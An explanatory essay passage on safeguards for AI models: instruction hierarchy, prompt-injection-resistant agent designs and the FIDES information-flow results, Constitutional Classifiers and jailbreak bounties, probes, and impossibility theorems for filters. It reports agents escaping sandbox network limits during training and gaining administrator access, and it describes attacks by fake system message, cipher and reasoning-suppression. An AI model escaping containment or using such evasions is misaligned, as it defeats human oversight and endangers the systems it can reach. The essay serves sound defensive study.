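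Ranking instructions limits this danger because a user cannot gain the developer's authority by claiming it. Guo and colleagues tested attacks that insert a fake system message handing control to the attacker. Their training made GPT-5 mini more resistant to them, but people who adapted their attacks still got past the improved model in about 12% of cases. Anthropic also trained models on system prompts describing situations that supposedly make it acceptable to help with a harmful request. The Model Spec keeps some firm limits that no argument from a user can change.

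An attacker can also try to stop the model from thinking. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made o1-mini cut its reasoning short, which made it easier to fool. o1-preview resisted this prompt much better, though a different one might have worked on it. A monitor could at least flag replies that follow unusually little reasoning.

Finally, a model that follows its policy is only as safe as the policy. BlueDot's article points out that deliberative alignment helps a model follow rules but doesn't determine which rules it should have. In the example about privacy tools, OpenAI's policy allowed the answer, so even a model that fully understood and always followed the policy would have given the attacker the information.

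## Which safeguards do not depend on what the model understands?

Permissions and filters both sit outside the main model, but improvements to that model affect them differently. A missing permission restricts the model in the same way however capable it becomes. A filter that looks for requests about weapons has to interpret every message it screens, so it can miss requests that a more capable main model understands.

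### Permissions and restricted tools

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) proposes treating the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs. When the model requests to open a file, run a command or contact a website, separate software called a reference monitor checks the request against a written policy and allows or blocks it. The monitor does not consider the reason for the request, so it works equally well whether the model is mistaken, tricked or pursuing its own aims.

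This arrangement follows some old rules of computer security. Under least privilege, each component gets only the permissions its task requires. Under complete mediation, every request has to pass through the monitor. If the monitor works correctly, a developer can remove permissions from the policy without unblocking anything.

The paper traces eleven real attacks on AI agents to violations of such rules, and in all of them, information went somewhere it should not have. For example, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code needed a person's approval to run many commands that could send data to unknown addresses. Its developers had left one such command off the list, which let an attacker extract secret keys from a programmer's computer.

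Writing the policy is harder than enforcing it. A phone app does a fixed job, so its developer can list the permissions in advance, but an agent's job changes with each conversation. A simple program also cannot enforce a rule such as "do not share sensitive data", because it cannot determine which data is sensitive. If a developer has a language model translate the rule into exact permissions, the safeguard again depends on what a model understands, in this case the model writing the policy.

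### Keeping instructions apart from data

Limiting an agent's permissions is not enough to prevent prompt injection. An email assistant needs permission to send email, so a planted instruction could make it send an email the user didn't want. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes ways to build an agent so that untrusted text cannot trigger any consequential action.

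The simplest of these safeguards is to let the model choose only from a fixed list of actions and never show it the results. For example, a customer service chatbot might only be able to send customers a link to their last order or point them to the password settings.

A more flexible agent can commit to a plan before it reads anything untrusted. If the user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, the plan is to read the calendar and then email the boss. An instruction planted in the calendar can't add a step or change the recipient, but it can still alter the text of the email.

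Another design splits the work between two models. A privileged model plans and uses tools but never sees untrusted text, which is read by a quarantined model that has no tools. If the quarantined model finds an address in a web page, ordinary software stores it under a label, and the privileged model can use the label in a command without seeing the address. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also describe a version in which the agent writes its plan as a computer program, and cite the framework in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) as an example.

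Costa and colleagues at Microsoft measured what a related design costs in completed tasks. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built an agent called FIDES that attaches labels to all the data it handles. One label records whether the data come from a trusted source, and another can record who may read them. Combined data get the stricter label:

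trusted + untrusted = untrusted

readers of the combination = readers of A ∩ readers of B

If Alice and Bob may read one document, and Bob and Carol may read another, only Bob may read a summary of both. Before each consequential action, the program checks the labels against a policy. For instance, it might refuse to schedule a bank transfer if the model has read any untrusted text.

Such a rule would leave an agent that had to read its user's email unable to act, so FIDES hides untrusted text from the planning model. Suppose the user wants a calendar entry if any recent email asks for a meeting. A quarantined model reads the emails and returns only yes or no, which gives an attacker little opportunity to insert an instruction. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the details, and the planning model passes them to the calendar without seeing them.

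The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo, which has 97 simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks and 36 planted attacks. With GPT-4o and no policy checks, an ordinary agent fell for attacks 152 times and FIDES 21 times. With the checks on, neither carried out an attack that violated the policies. The table shows the share of tasks each completed without attacks.

| Agent, using GPT-4o | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack messaging |
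|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The checks cut the ordinary agent's average completion rate across the four settings from about 84% to 42%, and FIDES recovered only 8 percentage points of that loss. Some failures were intended, because many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids.

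The safeguard limited the agent less when the model was better. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%, because o1 was better at working with hidden data. The attack counts come from GPT-4o, but ordinary software enforces the policy, so the protection should be the same with a more capable model such as o1.

The perfect score against attacks has limits. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, but a real company would have to label its data without knowing where attacks will come from. The policies also allowed some harmless-looking actions that an attacker had asked for, such as sending a Slack message without a link. And the checks do not correct the agent's bad judgement. In one task, the agent had to change a password if it found a suspicious payment. It saw only the amounts and dates, decided that a large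 payment was suspicious, and changed the password without breaking any rule.

How much usefulness a system loses to information-flow control also depends on how a developer divides the work between agents. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) analyses systems as networks and finds that denser networks lose less. A language model mixes everything it reads, so for now its output has to carry the labels of all its inputs. After enough steps, nearly everything may be labelled untrusted or secret.

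### What if a capable model finds a way out?

A sandbox stays equally effective as models improve only if it has no flaws that a better model could find. If it has an undiscovered flaw, its protection depends partly on the model not finding that flaw, even though the developer thinks of the sandbox as a fixed barrier.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a case of this during OpenAI's internal training and evaluation, when the company had switched off some of the models' own safeguards. Agents that were supposed to be isolated got around their network restrictions through a shared service meant for supplying software packages. While pursuing their test tasks, and with no outside attacker directing them, they compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster.

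The paper argues that the incident shows poor implementation, not a failure of containment in general. The shared service could make connections that the agents could not make directly, so the barrier did not cover every route. This is a fair reply, but developers still have to find every route before the agents do. Finding them all is easier in a small program built for one purpose than in a large general service. The main model's ability matters here too, because the next model may be able to exploit a flaw that no current model can.

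### Guard models and what they cost

Limiting a model's permissions does little when the answer itself is harmful. A chatbot with no tools can still explain how to make a poison, so developers also use guard models to screen text.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic trained guards against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:

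1. Write a "constitution", here a list of permitted and forbidden subjects. Explaining the properties of household chemicals is permitted, for example, and helping someone acquire restricted chemicals is not.
2. Have a language model without the usual safety training write requests and answers on both lists.
3. Translate and paraphrase these examples, and add attacks written by another model.
4. Fine-tune one classifier on the requests and another on the answers.

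The second classifier estimates after each token whether the full answer will be harmful and can stop the answer partway through. A developer can cover a new danger by revising the list and generating new examples.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. They could earn up to $15,000 for finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that would work on all ten forbidden questions. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more of attempts, nobody got answers to all ten that were even half as detailed as an unguarded model's. But the prototype would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, so it was too strict to use.

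An improved version of the classifiers blocked more than 95% of a set of jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, with a larger increase for chemistry questions, and running the model took 23.7% more computation. Anthropic has since said that participants in a bug bounty programme found one universal jailbreak for the first generation of classifiers.

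*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor. Its classifier reads each answer together with the request, which makes disguised content easier to recognise. A first check that uses very little compute covers all traffic and passes the most suspicious 5.5% to a larger classifier. Many false alarms are acceptable at this first stage because it doesn't refuse anything itself.

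The table compares the stages of this work. A jailbreak is high-risk if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Request and answer together | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
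| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is the lower cost. If the older design added about 24% to the cost of running a model, the final system would add roughly 1%. The paper compares the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the earlier 0.38%, but the paper's own version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%, so the new design probably explains little of that drop.

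The evidence on jailbreaks is weaker than it looks. Testers found one high-risk jailbreak in 198,000 attempts on the final system. They would have expected between one and two at the two-stage system's rate, so this result does not show that the final system is safer. Even at the older design's rate, they would have expected only about four. Experts outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

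### Can a weaker model guard a stronger one?

A guard usually has to cost less to run than the model it protects, which tends to make it less capable. This conflicts with the "safety-capability parity" that Wei and colleagues call for, in which safeguards are as sophisticated as the model. Every new ability gives users another way to express a harmful request or receive a harmful answer. Developers cannot easily prepare for this, because new abilities can appear unpredictably and even human reviewers may struggle with disguised text.

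Gaps in the guard's understanding help the attacker. Suppose a guard blocks 95% of the harmful exchanges it can read and none of the others. If it can read everything the main model can, 5% get through. If the main model then learns to read new kinds of text that the guard cannot, and a fifth of harmful exchanges use them, the share that gets through rises to 24% (0.8 × 5% + 20%), even though the guard has not changed.

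Anthropic's results partly support this. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers of five sizes on the same data and found that larger ones caught more jailbreaks. Zhu and colleagues' tests are also consistent with it, since complex ciphers got past Anthropic's filters more than half the time, though accuracy fell considerably.

However, a guard can apparently provide useful protection without being as capable as the main model. Anthropic's final system used a classifier built from the small model Haiku 4.5 to guard the stronger Sonnet 4.5. The guard's task is easier because it only has to recognise a dangerous answer, not produce one. None of these experiments kept the guard fixed while the main model improved, which would directly test Wei and colleagues' argument.

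A guard can also use what the main model has already understood. The cheap first check in Anthropic's system is a linear probe, which reads the main model's activations as it writes:

probability of harm = σ(weights · activations + constant)

The weights are learned in training, and σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate 4-billion-parameter classifier would need about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many.

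On about 7,000 recorded red-teaming exchanges, the probe did almost as well as the classifier built from Haiku 4.5, and combining the two worked better than either alone. The probe's mistakes overlapped less with the classifier's than the mistakes of two separate classifiers did with each other, which suggests that the probe detects something the classifiers miss. The probe also raised more false alarms on harmless science questions.

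A probe should help most when the main model understands a request that a separate guard cannot. But it can detect only what is clear in the main model's activations. Like Balani and Panda's detector in Amharic, a probe could miss a harmful request in a language the model knows poorly, even if the model understood enough to answer it.

The other reply to Wei and colleagues is to upgrade the guard along with the model, as Anthropic did when it replaced a classifier based on Haiku 3.5 with one based on Haiku 4.5. This keeps the gap between the two from widening only if developers do it with every new model. A probe also needs retraining each time, because it is fitted to one model's activations.

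### What theory says about perfect filters

Mathematical arguments suggest that no filter can catch everything, even with unlimited effort from its developer. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, define a filter as a procedure that passes permitted texts unchanged and replaces all others, for example with a refusal. Their main argument concerns filters that judge a model's answers by meaning:

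1. A harmful text remains harmful in code if the reader can decode it.
2. The filter does not know which codes the reader can decode.
3. Any harmless-looking text could therefore be a harmful one in some code.
4. A filter that must block every harmful text has to block everything. If it allows anything, it cannot guarantee that the text is harmless.

The proof assumes that the model can accurately apply any code the user describes. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that models in 2023 often could not, though tools for running programs would help. Filters therefore benefited from the main model's inability to apply some codes, and that benefit shrinks as models improve.

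The proof also assumes that the filter sees only the answer. Anthropic's newer classifiers see the request too, and its probe reads the model's activations, so the proof does not cover them directly. The proof does not rule out a filter that blocks most harmful answers, because it addresses only whether a filter can be guaranteed to catch them all.

Glukhov and colleagues add two further limits. First, Rice's theorem (1953) implies that no general procedure can determine from a program's text whether the program will behave in a forbidden way. Strictly, the theorem applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory, but people who write virus scanners face a similar difficulty in practice. Second, a user may assemble something harmful from answers that are harmless on their own. The user must know how the parts fit together, so this method is less useful to a beginner.

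*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to Wei and colleagues' argument, because its main theorem depends on the filter being weaker than the model. The theorem uses time-lock puzzles, which encrypt a message so that opening it takes a set amount of computation. A puzzle is quick to make but slow to open, even with many computers working at once. It looks like random data to a filter that doesn't have enough time to open it.

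Ball and colleagues prove that a model could exist that opens such puzzles and obeys the instructions inside, and that no filter much faster than the model could distinguish prompts containing the puzzles from innocent ones. The proof assumes that secure time-lock puzzles exist and that the filter has no access to the model's internal workings while people are using it. It also uses an artificial model, built to look for hidden instructions and follow them. The theorem therefore shows that no such filter works for every possible model, but it doesn't show that filtering fails for any model now on sale. Ball and colleagues reply that attackers have exploited flaws that once seemed purely theoretical, including one used to steal more than $60 million in the cryptocurrency Ethereum in 2016.

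A second theorem covers filters on answers and applies even if the filter runs longer than the model. It assumes that some answers have harmful consequences that no efficient program can detect. This is easiest to imagine for something like a complicated business plan, where even an expert might not foresee the damage.

From these results, Ball and colleagues conclude that a developer cannot put intelligence in one system and judgement in another. A filter much weaker than the model can miss things. If the filter is as powerful as the model, the developer has to explain why it is trustworthy, and might as well use it in place of the model. The conclusion is strongest for filters that see only prompts and answers. A probe is not a separate system in this sense, because it draws on the main model's processing.

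### Deciding who may ask

Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating misuse as a security problem and controlling access as well as content. Their proposed system sorts users and sources of text into trusted and untrusted, and limits what the untrusted ones can reach. It can do this without working out the meaning of every message.

A company could apply the same idea to dangerous knowledge by checking people's identity and employment before giving them fuller access. Vaccine researchers might then use a model with a looser biology filter than the public gets. The check depends on a person's credentials, not on the wording of a request. It can fail if a verified user has bad intentions or loses control of an account. It also shuts out honest people without the right credentials, such as students. Most public chatbot users will never be checked this way, so the developer still needs a filter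 for them.
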